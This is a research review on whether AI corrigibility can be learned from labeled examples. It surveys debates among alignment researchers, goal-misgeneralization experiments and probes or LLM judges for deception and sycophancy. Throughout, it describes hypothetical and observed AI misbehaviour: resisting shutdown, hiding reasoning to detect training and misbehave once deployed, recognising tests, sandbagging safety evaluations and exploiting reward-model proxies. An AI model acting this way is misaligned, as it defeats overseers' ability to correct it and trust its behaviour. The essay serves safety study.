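3. Training on labeled examples is therefore very unlikely to reach the core, even though it is short.

The last step seems to conflict with the evidence that neural networks favor simple rules. If corrigibility has a short description, training should have a fair chance of finding it. Yudkowsky answers that a short description does not help much when everything else the AI learns works against corrigibility.

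### A mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky explains this with the false belief that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). He thinks one could describe fairly briefly a superintelligence that holds this belief and acts on it even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. This mind never learns to keep the belief away from the rest of its thinking and refuses to repair the fault, but it can learn and improve itself in every other way.

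Now imagine people trying to produce this mind from labeled examples. They mark as correct whatever they think would follow if 51 were prime:

| Question | Answer the labelers want | Answer from ordinary arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Is 51 prime? | Yes | No |
| Can 51 chairs stand in three equal rows? | No | Yes, with 17 in each |
| What are the prime factors of 102? | 2 and 51 | 2, 3 and 17 |
| What is 3 × 17? | Anything but 51 | 51 |

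The labelers do not understand the mind they are trying to create well enough to say how it would answer the last question. If they decide that 3 × 17 is 50, then 17 + 17 + 17 must also be 50, or multiplication is no longer repeated addition.

The learner can get nearly every label right without believing that 51 is prime in any sense that matters. It only has to answer "prime" whenever a question resembles the labelers' questions and use ordinary arithmetic for everything else. Yudkowsky compares the attempt to "trying to lift 10 pounds of weirdness with an ounce of understanding".

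He expects the same with deference. A robot's general skills, such as getting around obstacles and keeping its tools working, would all tend to lead it to keep its owner away from the off switch until its work is done. Training it with labels that reward stopping might teach it to stop only in situations like the labeled ones.

Most goals are not anti-natural in this sense. An AI could study the world forever without discovering that it ought to make paperclips, so somebody has to give it that goal. Once it has the goal, though, it won't find a reason to drop it just by thinking more clearly. Yudkowsky thinks a deferential AI would keep finding reasons to stop deferring as its thinking became clearer.

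The comparison is unfair to deference in one respect, because arithmetic will keep contradicting the belief that 51 is prime, but no fact contradicts a wish to leave one's owner in charge. Deference conflicts with good planning only if the agent also wants something that a correction would set back, which is why Harms proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Yudkowsky claims more broadly that a lack of deference follows from "almost any detailed shape that cognition can take", but he supports this mainly with analogies.

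One analogy is a person whose parents raised him strictly to believe in God and defer to the Bible. He may still be devout at 20, but Yudkowsky expects that his way of forming beliefs would eventually break down if his intelligence kept increasing. Another is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but did not produce people who defer to natural selection. Both analogies describe creatures that already had many other desires and beliefs, so we can infer little from them about a mind whose makers managed to give it only one.

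### Small errors and strong search

Yudkowsky had a separate objection that would apply even if deference were perfectly natural. Engineers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the examples. Yudkowsky expected the trained network to mostly match the labels, but with irregularities he called "squiggles". For example, an image classifier can mislabel a picture that has been altered so slightly that it still looks ordinary to people. He did not expect any realistic amount of extra computing power to remove the squiggles.

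Rare classifier errors matter more when an agent searches for plans that pass. Suppose a classifier wrongly approves one in a million harmful plans. An agent that tries three million different harmful plans and keeps any that pass has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, even though the classifier is no less accurate. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

Labels also cannot easily show that a system does only what people wanted. Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run the program and check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does not also vary the computer's memory use in a way that sends out cellphone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's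 properties, but neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expected exact imitation to be practical.

Christiano agreed that these difficulties were real. He hoped that a smarter overseer with access to the agent's inner workings would detect unwanted side effects, and that people would search for situations in which the agent was likely to fail. He also did not need any of this to work on the first attempt. He compared the process to writing a cryptography library, which takes a lot of debugging at first but can then keep messages safe from ever faster computers if its users raise the security settings.

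Christiano put the chance that alignment is this sort of problem at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% sure that it is not. The disagreement is large, but Christiano's figure still leaves plenty of room for alignment to need continual repair.

### Designing a training set without knowing the general rule

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in 2025 in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints the main passages. They expect training for corrigibility to produce "brittle proxies", behaviors that look good in training but would go badly wrong in a smarter AI. An AI that has learned to predict human writing might also pass tests by playing the part of a corrigible AI.

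Yudkowsky and Soares explain anti-naturalness more concretely than Yudkowsky did in 2018. Solving hard problems means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles instead of giving up. A programmer's safeguard is also an obstacle whenever it makes a goal harder to reach, so an AI could get past it using the same habits of thought that produce a clever invention. Engineers could try to make the AI suspend those habits when someone is correcting it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think such an exception would be fragile.

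Their strongest point about labeled examples concerns addition. Someone who knows a few sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16, but not what addition is in general, will have trouble designing a training set for it or testing whether a learner has understood it. Neither of these sums requires carrying, so a learner that adds each column separately and drops any carry gets both right, but answers 28 for 19 + 19. Anyone who understands addition would notice the gap and include a sum such as 8 + 5. Nobody knows what corresponds to carrying in corrigibility, so nobody can tell whether the examples leave it out.

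The 2025 account relies partly on the failure to find a formula. In the shutdown example from *Corrigibility*, an agent has no reason to interfere with its button when the task and the shutdown are both worth 100 points. But if a setback later reduces the value of the task to 60, the agent gains 40 points by getting somebody to press the button. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if there were a natural way for a mind to accept correction, it would probably show up in simple mathematical models, and their workshops found none. This is only weak evidence, since they also admit that the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

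Readers also objected to the theory behind these models, which treats a capable agent as one that always maximizes a single consistent score. One critic pointed out that animals, people, companies and language models do not behave this way, and that a perfect maximizer would need an impossible amount of computation. A defender compared the theory to Newton's theory of gravity, which is useful though not exactly right. But physicists know when Newton's theory fails, and nobody has a comparable rule for predicting when a mind will behave like a maximizer. This is a good reason to doubt that the shutdown models justify great confidence about real AI systems. The objection does not affect the point about addition, which needs no theory of rational agents.

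Another reader complained that pessimists count an AI's resistance to correction as confirmation of their theory, but when later work finds a more ordinary explanation, they say the theory is only about superintelligence. Carlsmith similarly argues that people who learn from AI's bad behavior in unfamiliar situations should also learn from its good behavior.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

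Christiano largely accepts the first step of Yudkowsky's argument. In 2017 he said that Yudkowsky's idea of a simple core matched his own sense that corrigible behavior is easy to learn, and not only for humans. He gave roughly even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analyzing AI systems. But he did not think anyone had to write that concept down before training an AI to be corrigible.

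He also argued that an AI need not be perfectly corrigible at first. An assistant that is slightly wrong about its owner's wishes can still know that she wants it to get them right. If it is corrigible, it will help her find the error. When it helps build a new assistant, it will try to give that assistant her actual wishes instead of its own mistaken version. Christiano called this a broad basin of attraction, because AIs with a range of initial flaws would all move toward corrigibility.

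An assistant that accepts corrections only because they usually serve its own long-term goals has no such basin. Even a small difference between those goals and its owner's could make it fight her.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives another argument for the basin by comparing corrigibility to extreme caution. A person who is very worried about making mistakes wants to get better at noticing them, and so becomes even more careful. But Christiano also agreed that corrigibility might not be safely learnable or might not be self-correcting, and that he would be far more pessimistic about his whole plan if so.

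Critics doubted the basin argument's claim that a nearly corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible. One imagined an AI that grows fond of a second person while helping its supervisor. It decides to keep helping the supervisor unless the supervisor ever tries to hurt that person. This exception seems harmless because the case will probably never arise, but it means the AI is no longer corrigible. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story about a humanlike AI, but said the argument for the basin was one too.

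Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky separated three questions:

1. Can people combine several agents into a stronger one without introducing a new drive to resist correction?
2. How easy is it to learn to be corrigible? More exactly, how much larger must a model be if it has to behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job?
3. If people train a model to be corrigible in one situation, how likely is it to be corrigible in a new one?

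Christiano thought Yudkowsky was mostly talking about the third question, and wrote, "I don't care about question 3." He later said this was much too strong. He cared about the question and thought it worth studying, but his plan did not rely on corrigibility carrying over to new situations. His optimism is therefore poor evidence that a system trained on labeled examples will extend them correctly.

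Anti-naturalness could still matter for his second question, because it might make corrigibility hard to train. One participant in the discussion thought training a useful model to be corrigible would be about as hard as training one to believe that 51 is prime. Christiano thought the difficulty might be modest. Neither had measurements.

Christiano was relying partly on adversarial training to get good behavior on every input. The same participant imagined an AI that spends 99% of its thinking on acting corrigibly and a well-hidden 1% on working out whether it is still in training, so that it can misbehave once training ends. Christiano replied that a search during training could succeed if it was much more likely than ordinary use to find an input that triggered the bad behavior. He proposed making the search easier, for example by looking for any input that makes the AI think something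 even slightly suspicious. Whether this is possible against an AI that hides its thoughts well is an open question, and the answer depends on methods for searching and inspecting rather than on labels.

Another question in the discussion was whether an AI can learn corrigibility if nobody has a clear definition of an agent. Christiano compared this to building something that the wind will push. The builder has to know enough about wind to design a sail, but does not need a complete definition of wind or have to give the object one. This is a good answer to the demand for a definition, but sailmakers can test their sails in real wind, and it is less clear what the equivalent is for an AI that does not exist yet.

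### Can a strange classifier be reliable enough?

In a different reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith grants that AI systems built with current methods may have strange motives, but argues that such systems can still behave safely. Altered pictures show that image classifiers don't recognize cats quite as humans do, yet the classifiers are reliable enough for many practical uses, even on pictures unlike those in their training data. If training must fail because too many rules fit the examples, it should have failed for these classifiers too.

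Suppose one AI refuses to lie because it cares about honesty, while another cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but sometimes differs from it elsewhere. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in an important case that it actually encounters. People's concepts of honesty also differ. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical act is honest, but that alone is no reason to expect Bob to lie in an emergency.

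Carlsmith thinks small differences between concepts matter less for classifying than for maximizing. Recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar picture is easier than making the most catlike picture possible, because the search for an extreme will exploit any oddity in the concept. He hopes corrigibility can work like a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest thing to say. A corrigible AI could likewise rule out actions that undermine its principal, then choose the most useful of the rest.

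This also answers part of the argument from anti-naturalness. An agent that aimed to maximize its obedience over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot obey orders while it is off. An agent that only checks whether its present action follows its instructions has no such reason, so it would obey an order to stop even if it could never obey another.

The filter still has to withstand an agent that searches for ways around it, which is the problem Soares and colleagues raised about penalizing deception. If the agent considers millions of harmful schemes, the earlier calculation about rare errors applies to the filter too. Carlsmith counts this among the biggest problems for corrigibility, along with deciding how much weight the filter should have. If the weight is too low, a tempting goal will override the filter, and if it is too high, the AI will be too cautious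 about breaking rules to be much use. He would therefore also limit what the AI can do.

His comparison with cats also assumes that the training labels are accurate and that the AI is not deliberately misleading its makers. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AI with strange motives to refuse power over people. His reply shows that a slightly wrong concept need not lead to disaster, but not that labeled examples will produce a good enough concept.

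### Harms and Gillen

In 2024, Harms was more hopeful than Yudkowsky. He had adopted Christiano's basin argument and expected a nearly corrigible AI to help its makers correct it. Late in 2025 he debated this with Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*. Both thought that companies should not be building superintelligence, but that if somebody insisted on building it, corrigibility would be a better target than human values because it leaves more room to fix mistakes. They disagreed about whether training an AI and repairing its flaws one by one could make it corrigible.

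Harms argued that near misses are more dangerous for some goals than for others. He imagined a "Sleepy Bot" whose only goal is to be switched off. If its makers got that goal slightly wrong, they might build an AI that wants never to be switched on again and takes over the world to make sure of it. A slightly flawed corrigible AI, by contrast, might notice that certain prompts could turn it against its makers and warn them before that happened.

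He also used shipbuilding to explain why he wants a single principle behind the labels. A shipbuilder who works from a list of parts may remember the mast and the watertight hull but forget that strong winds can capsize a ship. A shipbuilder who understands seaworthiness could design for wind even if it weren't on the list.

Gillen had more trouble seeing a simple core, but his main objection would hold even if there is one. He argued that corrigibility has to be simple according to the training process's inductive bias, which may not match what a person finds simple. Harms replied that simplicity is relative, and that corrigibility is at least much simpler than a long list of desirable traits or a complete theory of what is good.

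This reply does not answer the objection. A learner with a set of labels chooses among rules that fit the labels, not between corrigibility and moral philosophy. Even if corrigibility is far simpler than human values, the learner could still choose the obedience rule or the approval rule.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) uses an analogy to argue against repairing flaws one by one. An engineer must build a new kind of cargo ship and promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but can test it only on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling, which the engineer fixes. The hard part is everything the lake cannot show, such as the force of ocean waves and the effects of salt. The engineer can allow for these by working out how the ocean differs from the lake, but not by fixing only what goes wrong in the tests.

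A flaw in an AI's deference might appear only after the AI has helped to run ten large research projects, made approved improvements to itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen gives the example of a person who decides what to do by imagining what a mentor would say, but only when the mentor seems likely to know better. The person does this nearly always when young, and stops entirely once confident of knowing more than the mentor. An AI with this habit could earn perfect labels throughout its training, then stop deferring as soon as it thought itself wiser than its principal.

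More labels might make such a flaw harder to find. If engineers notice bad behavior in a test, they can easily add examples of it to the training data and train it away. That may remove the cause, or it may only teach the AI to pass that test, in which case the engineers also lose the evidence that something was wrong. Increasing the AI's abilities slowly and testing it at every stage would help less than one might hope, because by the time the flaw matters, the AI may be clever enough to recognize a test.

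Gillen accepts that better testing improves the odds a little, but he thinks testers will run out of visible problems to fix long before they have fixed the serious ones. He concludes that this way of building very capable AI is nearly certain to fail. His method supports much less confidence than that. He imagines flaws that would escape every test and judges how likely each one is, and he admits that such a search could exaggerate the danger. His ship example does show why passing more tests is not enough without some theory of how later conditions will differ.

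In a 2025 essay, Harms withdrew his formula for corrigibility and made two concessions prompted by conversations with Gillen. The first was about the basin, the idea that a nearly corrigible AI will move closer to full corrigibility as its makers correct it. An AI can behave almost corrigibly, yet its makers might have to build an almost entirely different system to remove the last flaw. Small changes to a network's weights can also cause large changes in its behavior, so an engineer's adjustment might make the AI less corrigible.

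His other concession was about feedback. A mechanic can replace parts in a new engine until a grinding noise stops, but the fault that caused it may still be there. People find that out by driving the car, but finding out that way with a very capable AI could be a catastrophe, so engineers would need a theory of which warning signs to look for. Harms now expects that without one, they will run out of useful warnings long before their AI is robustly corrigible. He still considers corrigibility the least bad goal, but no longer thinks that aiming for it and correcting mistakes is likely to be enough.

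### What the disagreements are about

Yudkowsky, Christiano and Harms all think corrigibility probably has a fairly simple core, or is at least simpler than human values. Gillen is unsure. Even if the other three are right, his and Yudkowsky's objections to the training method would still stand.

The dispute about the training method is over whether gradient descent on labeled behavior will produce the intended rule or a proxy with irregularities. Carlsmith expects the result to be good enough more often than Yudkowsky does. Christiano's plan would add a search for bad inputs and an inspection of the model's reasoning, and Harms now wants a theory of how the AI will change. Researchers can learn a good deal about this question by training models on one range of cases and testing them on another.

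Anti-naturalness is mainly a claim about very capable systems, and tests on weaker ones cannot settle it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such tests to making a coworker called Bob the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still remove him. Carlsmith is mostly concerned with AI systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes people can use to make later ones safer. So he could be right that deference trained into those systems will hold up well enough, even if Yudkowsky is right that it would not survive in a superintelligence.

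## How do classifiers extend abstract behavioral labels to new situations?

Researchers have trained classifiers on labels such as "deceptive", "harmful" and "follows the instruction", then tested them on cases unlike the training examples. Like "corrigible", these labels depend on what a behavior means in context, so no list of words or gestures can define them. Most classifiers did very well on familiar cases, but on new ones some did well and others did worse than chance.

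### Coins and cash offers

The best-known early example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, much as the obedience and control rules both fit all eight household cases.

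Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, agents kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training. Variety helped in both games, but no one could have predicted how much was needed.

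In the CoinRun agents, one part of the network, the actor, chose the moves, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. Both learned from the same rewards, but the actor came to rely on direction as a proxy and the critic on location. A system's judgments, such as the critic's estimates, can therefore go wrong in different ways from its actions, even when both come from the same training.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, looked for similar failures in language models. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses better followed an instruction, and tested them on 69 distribution shifts, each pairing one set of training cases with a different set of test cases. In one initially promising result, a reward model built on the language model LLaMA-30B and trained on Python programming instructions chose the right response to 84% of US history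 questions.

Clymer and colleagues then tested reward models on cases where following the instruction conflicted with something else. A simplified example asks for an animal that barks and forbids answering in capital letters, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often preferred the disobedient response. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

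To see what the reward model had learned, Clymer and colleagues compared it with a baseline that uses no labels and picks the response to which the original language model assigns the higher probability. The reward model's choice matched the baseline's on 70% of test cases, but matched the correct label on only 66%. They suspect that training picks up whatever features are common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable manner, though their evidence is weak. If they are right, training on corrigibility labels could have the same problem, because an agreeable assistant would earn the label "corrigible" in most easy cases.

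Accuracy on familiar cases was also a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. When training and test cases came from the same source, standard fine-tuning was 94% accurate, compared with 86% for a simpler method that reads a single direction in the model's internal activity. The simpler method did better on the 15 distribution shifts that Clymer and colleagues kept as a benchmark, but its accuracy was near or below chance on six of them.

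### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong's term "model splintering" covers both the moved coin and Cora's discovery that "Prince" could mean several things. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explains that a model splinters when the features or concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept past the break. Sometimes there is only one sensible way to do this, as with a car painted a new color, which is obviously still a car. But the everyday idea of hot and cold can be extended in at least two ways, to the physicist's temperature or to the feeling of heat.

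Armstrong gives the example of a set of pictures in which smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". An AI can learn to prefer the "happy" pictures without distinguishing the smile from the word. Once it can edit the text, it can write "happy" on an unsmiling face, and it then matters whether the reward was for the smile or the word. Armstrong wants the AI to detect that the two features no longer go together and produce several candidate rewards, instead of continuing with whichever one it happened to learn.

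A huge number of features could fit the same labeled examples. Armstrong illustrates this with pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other, where a zero is always above a zero and a one is always above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use each curve of each digit, which makes hundreds of features. New, unlabeled pictures narrow these down. If many show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, other distinctions are useful.

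This makes the counting problem less daunting. A learner does not have to consider every rule that fits its examples, only the rules that disagree about cases it is likely to meet. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, turned the idea into a training method. They illustrate it with pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which a classifier could tell apart by the animal or by the background. Their network has several output "heads", each of which gives its own label to every picture. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

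(errors on labeled cases) + λ₁ × (mutual information between heads on unlabeled cases) + λ₂ × (imbalance in each head's answers)

The first term makes every head fit the examples. The second term uses mutual information, which measures how much one head's predictions tell us about another's. Suppose two heads each predict "cow" for half of the unlabeled pictures. If they always agree, their mutual information is 1 bit. If they always disagree, it is still 1 bit, because the second head uses the same feature as the first and reverses its predictions. If they agree on half of the pictures, it is zero. The method therefore favors heads that rely on different features, such as the animal and the background, over heads that only disagree with each other. The third term stops a head from making the same prediction for nearly every picture. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal counts.

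Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds. The training pictures showed waterbirds only on water and land birds only on land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier got wrong most often. Two networks trained separately in the usual way got 34.8%. Using a few extra labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because neither network was very accurate. When they trained two heads to differ and chose the better one in the same way, accuracy was 82.4%.

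The method also reached 90.4% accuracy on tumor images from a hospital that had supplied no labeled training images, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. On a set of celebrity portraits, it reached only 55.0% on the hardest group, compared with 81.1% for an older method, when both could use labels for that group to adjust their settings.

Training heads to differ requires unlabeled cases in which some of the features appear without the others. An engineer worried about guests' orders could use recordings from a hotel, even before anyone has labeled the robot's actions there as corrigible or not. It is harder to get recordings of situations that have not happened yet, such as a robot designing a successor that no human can understand.

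Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a similar method on the coin game. After training on levels with the coin at the right, their system explored 50 levels with coins elsewhere, without receiving any rewards, and produced two candidate goals, which were to reach the right-hand end and to get the coin. A person looked at a picture of success under each goal and picked the coin. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals with no human choice, 59.1% for an ordinary agent, and 55.5% for one that just moved right at random heights. The method improved results, but the algorithm is proprietary and the test covered one game, so it is hard to judge how widely the method would work.

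### The score bar

A more recent experiment shows how a classifier can seem to have corrected its mistake when it has not. It uses a simple game called Humans, in which people run in from the left and the player must get them off the screen at the right. The player can make the front person drill through an obstacle or explode, which clears some obstacles but kills that person and anyone nearby. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar, and each explosion brings up a large yellow frowning face to show a human player that it was a mistake.

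The experimenter trained a reward model to recognize rescues in recordings of good human play. It was almost perfect on recordings held back from training, but tests with edited images showed that it had mostly learned to detect a growing score bar. It responded strongly when the bar grew without a rescue, and hardly at all to a rescue when the bar didn't grow.

An agent then trained to maximize the reward model's score learned to blow people up. The frowning face covered the score bar with yellow, and the model gave it a higher score than any real rescue. The agent produced such images by searching for high scores. They never appeared in the recordings of good play, so testing the model on more of those recordings would have missed the problem.

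The experimenter then tried to correct the reward model without further human labels. A second classifier could immediately distinguish the agent's high-scoring scenes from those in the human recordings, which suggested that something was wrong. The experimenter added the agent's scenes to the training data as negative examples and trained a new reward model. An agent trained on the new model saved nearly everyone.

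The negative examples taught the reward model to reject explosions and frowning faces, but a reader who repeated the experiment found that they had not taught it what a rescue was. The model still treated a growing bar as a rescue. It gave doctored scenes in which only the bar grew an average score of 0.578 before the negative examples and 0.597 afterwards, and it still gave almost nothing to rescues in which the bar stayed still. This was true with any number of negative examples up to 720.

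The reader attributed this to the negative examples coming from actual play. There, the bar grows whenever someone is saved, so no example could show that a rescue counts without the bar growing. The reader then altered scenes of real rescues so that the bar did not move, and labeled them positive. With as few as 40 of these scenes, the reward model began to recognize rescues without the bar growing. Its score for a growing bar alone also fell, from 0.516 to 0.191, even though nobody had labeled such a scene negative. Both changes carried over to levels the model had not trained on.

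One reader's rerun of a small game is weak evidence, but the reasoning applies directly to corrigibility. In the eight household cases, every corrigible act is also an obedient one. Adding hundreds of examples of robots that disobey their owners and hide their faults would not change this. It would be more useful to add an example, labeled "corrigible", of a robot that refuses a guest's order to lock the owner out of its settings. But someone has to suspect the proxy before they can write such an example, and here the reader knew about the score bar because the experimenter had already found it.

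### Reading a model's activations

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from them. Because the language model has already learned many human concepts, the probe should only have to find the right one. Shah hoped training might find the concept of corrigibility in the same way.

Probes do not always find the concept they are trained to detect. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on the kinds of prompts they had seen in training. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 99.4% on these, but only 0.5% and 0.4% on two new collections of harmful prompts, nearly all of which it classified as harmless. Its harmless training prompts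 came from a collection of instructions and its harmful ones from a collection of questions, so it may have learned to tell instructions from questions.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by keeping the form of harmful prompts and replacing the content, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the prompts without making them any more or less harmful, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes also flagged as harmful 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Reading different layers of the model or using a more complex probe made little difference.

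Probes for deception have done better when the new cases resemble the old ones in form. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five kinds of probe on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The table gives the best probe's score on each set of cases:

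| Label | Training cases | Score on familiar cases | New cases | Score on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | The start of a true statement by an assistant told to be honest or deceptive | 1.000 | Identical answers that are honest in one situation and deceptive in another | 0.992 |
| Deceptive | The same | 1.000 | Honest and lying answers by characters with a reason to lie | 0.706 |
| High stakes | Single requests written by a language model | 0.996 | Real conversations with several turns | 0.774 |
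| Sycophantic | Replies that agree with or correct a professor's claim about cities, translations or companies | 0.976 | The same, about arithmetic | 0.879 |

The first two rows use the same deception training set. In that set and in the first row's new cases, the assistant gives the same answer whether or not it is being deceptive, and only the situation differs. The answers do differ in the second row's new cases, and Bajwa and Poesio suggest that this is why those cases were so much harder.

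The sycophancy result may also reflect a shortcut. A sycophantic reply repeats what the user said, so a probe could do well by detecting repetition. To discourage this, Bajwa and Poesio sensibly made honest agreement about 29% of the negative training cases, but they did not separately measure whether the probes could tell sycophantic from honest agreement.

A change of subject can be a particularly weak test. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that was trained on lies about geography and then perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. A similar test of corrigibility would move the eight household cases to a hospital and keep everything else the same, and a classifier that had learned the obedience rule would pass it easily.

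### A general pattern that training can miss

A probe may fail on new cases because the language model has no general concept for it to find, or because the model has the concept but the probe learned something else from its examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) presents good evidence for the second explanation in the case of truth.

Researchers used statements that were true or false by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or as a matter of ethics. Probes trained on any one of these kinds did well on the others, but they scored about 0.55, barely above chance, on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. In the other, a prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the statements broke the user's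 expectations.

This second label is debatable, since many people would not say that an actor who forgets to lie has lied. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. If a probe follows the literal truth and the labels follow the user's expectations, a low score shows that these are different concepts, but it doesn't show that either is incoherent. The competing definitions of corrigibility could produce a similar result.

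But a probe trained on ordinary falsehoods and both kinds of lying together did well on all of them, so the activations did contain a pattern covering all three, which training on one kind at a time had not found. This result strongly supports using varied examples. It is weaker evidence that the probe would recognize a new kind of lie, because every kind in the test had also been in training. Ying and colleagues warn that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

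Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found something similar with a single source of examples. They trained a probe on role-played lies, which then scored 0.706 on a model that concealed insider trading in a report and 0.606 on one that deliberately underperformed in a safety evaluation. They then split the training activations into their 100 main directions of variation and used labeled test cases to find the most useful ones. A probe trained on the same role-played lies, but using only about 15 of these directions, scored 0.929 and 0.832 on the same two tests.

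The original probe had relied most on directions that did not transfer. These seemed to reflect surface features of the role-playing scenarios, while the directions that did transfer expressed the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly. A developer facing a new situation would have no labeled test cases for finding the better directions. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each direction from its most extreme training examples and rate how well that direction was likely to generalize. Using only the 19 top-rated directions raised the score on insider trading to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap, and the score on deliberate underperformance to 0.662, closing 25%.

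The language model had learned enough about deception to predict which patterns were superficial, and this helped more on the insider trading report than on the less familiar test. The experiment used one small model and one source of training examples, so the size of the effect may differ with other models or examples. The approach could suit corrigibility because a description such as "someone gives an order and the robot follows it" would alert developers that a classifier relies on obedience.

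### Larger models

Using larger language models helps with some of these problems. Bajwa and Poesio cite earlier measurements in which the same probe for high-stakes conversations scored 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 with 27 billion and 0.916 with 70 billion. In experiments by Clymer and colleagues, larger reward models were better at generalizing from one subject to another or from easy problems to hard ones.

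Larger models did no better, on average, on the shifts designed to expose a wrong rule, such as the offers of $100. As the models grew, their mistakes matched the baseline's more closely. These models are now old and ranged only from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, but newer results also suggest that size doesn't help. The harmfulness probes of Wang and colleagues failed as badly on models with over 70 billion parameters as on small ones, and the truth probes of Ying and colleagues had similar blind spots at 8 billion and 70 billion.

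When two rules fit all the examples, a larger model may understand both perfectly well and still not know which one the labelers meant.

Later training can also change what a probe has to detect. Ying and colleagues compared language models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before chat training and 0.62 after it. A classifier that reads a model's activations may therefore need retesting after each update, including updates meant to make the model more corrigible.

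### Asking a language model for the label

Instead of training a probe, people can describe the label to a language model and ask it to judge each case. Wang and colleagues tried this with three of the models on which their probes had failed. The models correctly classified 96.5 to 100% of prompts, including the harmful ones that the probes had missed. So the models already had an adequate concept of harmfulness and could apply it when given the word "harmful", even though the probes had learned something else from hundreds of labeled prompts.

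Such judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 86.7% of decisions about whether a response broke a written rule, and pairs of humans agreed on 88.9%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement was about 54%, so the judge's kappa was (0.867 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.71. Kappa for the pairs of humans was 0.76.

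Other recent results are similar. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gave a small language model a written policy on harmful content and compared its verdicts with human labels on two large datasets. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.838 on one and 0.766 on the other. *Lies We Can See* (2026) had a judge identify different kinds of deception in records of a social game, which required inferring what a player intended. Kappa was 0.709 between the judge and humans and 0.792 between humans.

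The choice of judge matters, however. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) required judges of lying to have a kappa of at least 0.70 and no more than 15% false accusations. Only two of the candidate models met both requirements. The better one, GPT-5.1, had a kappa of 0.815 on 60 test cases.

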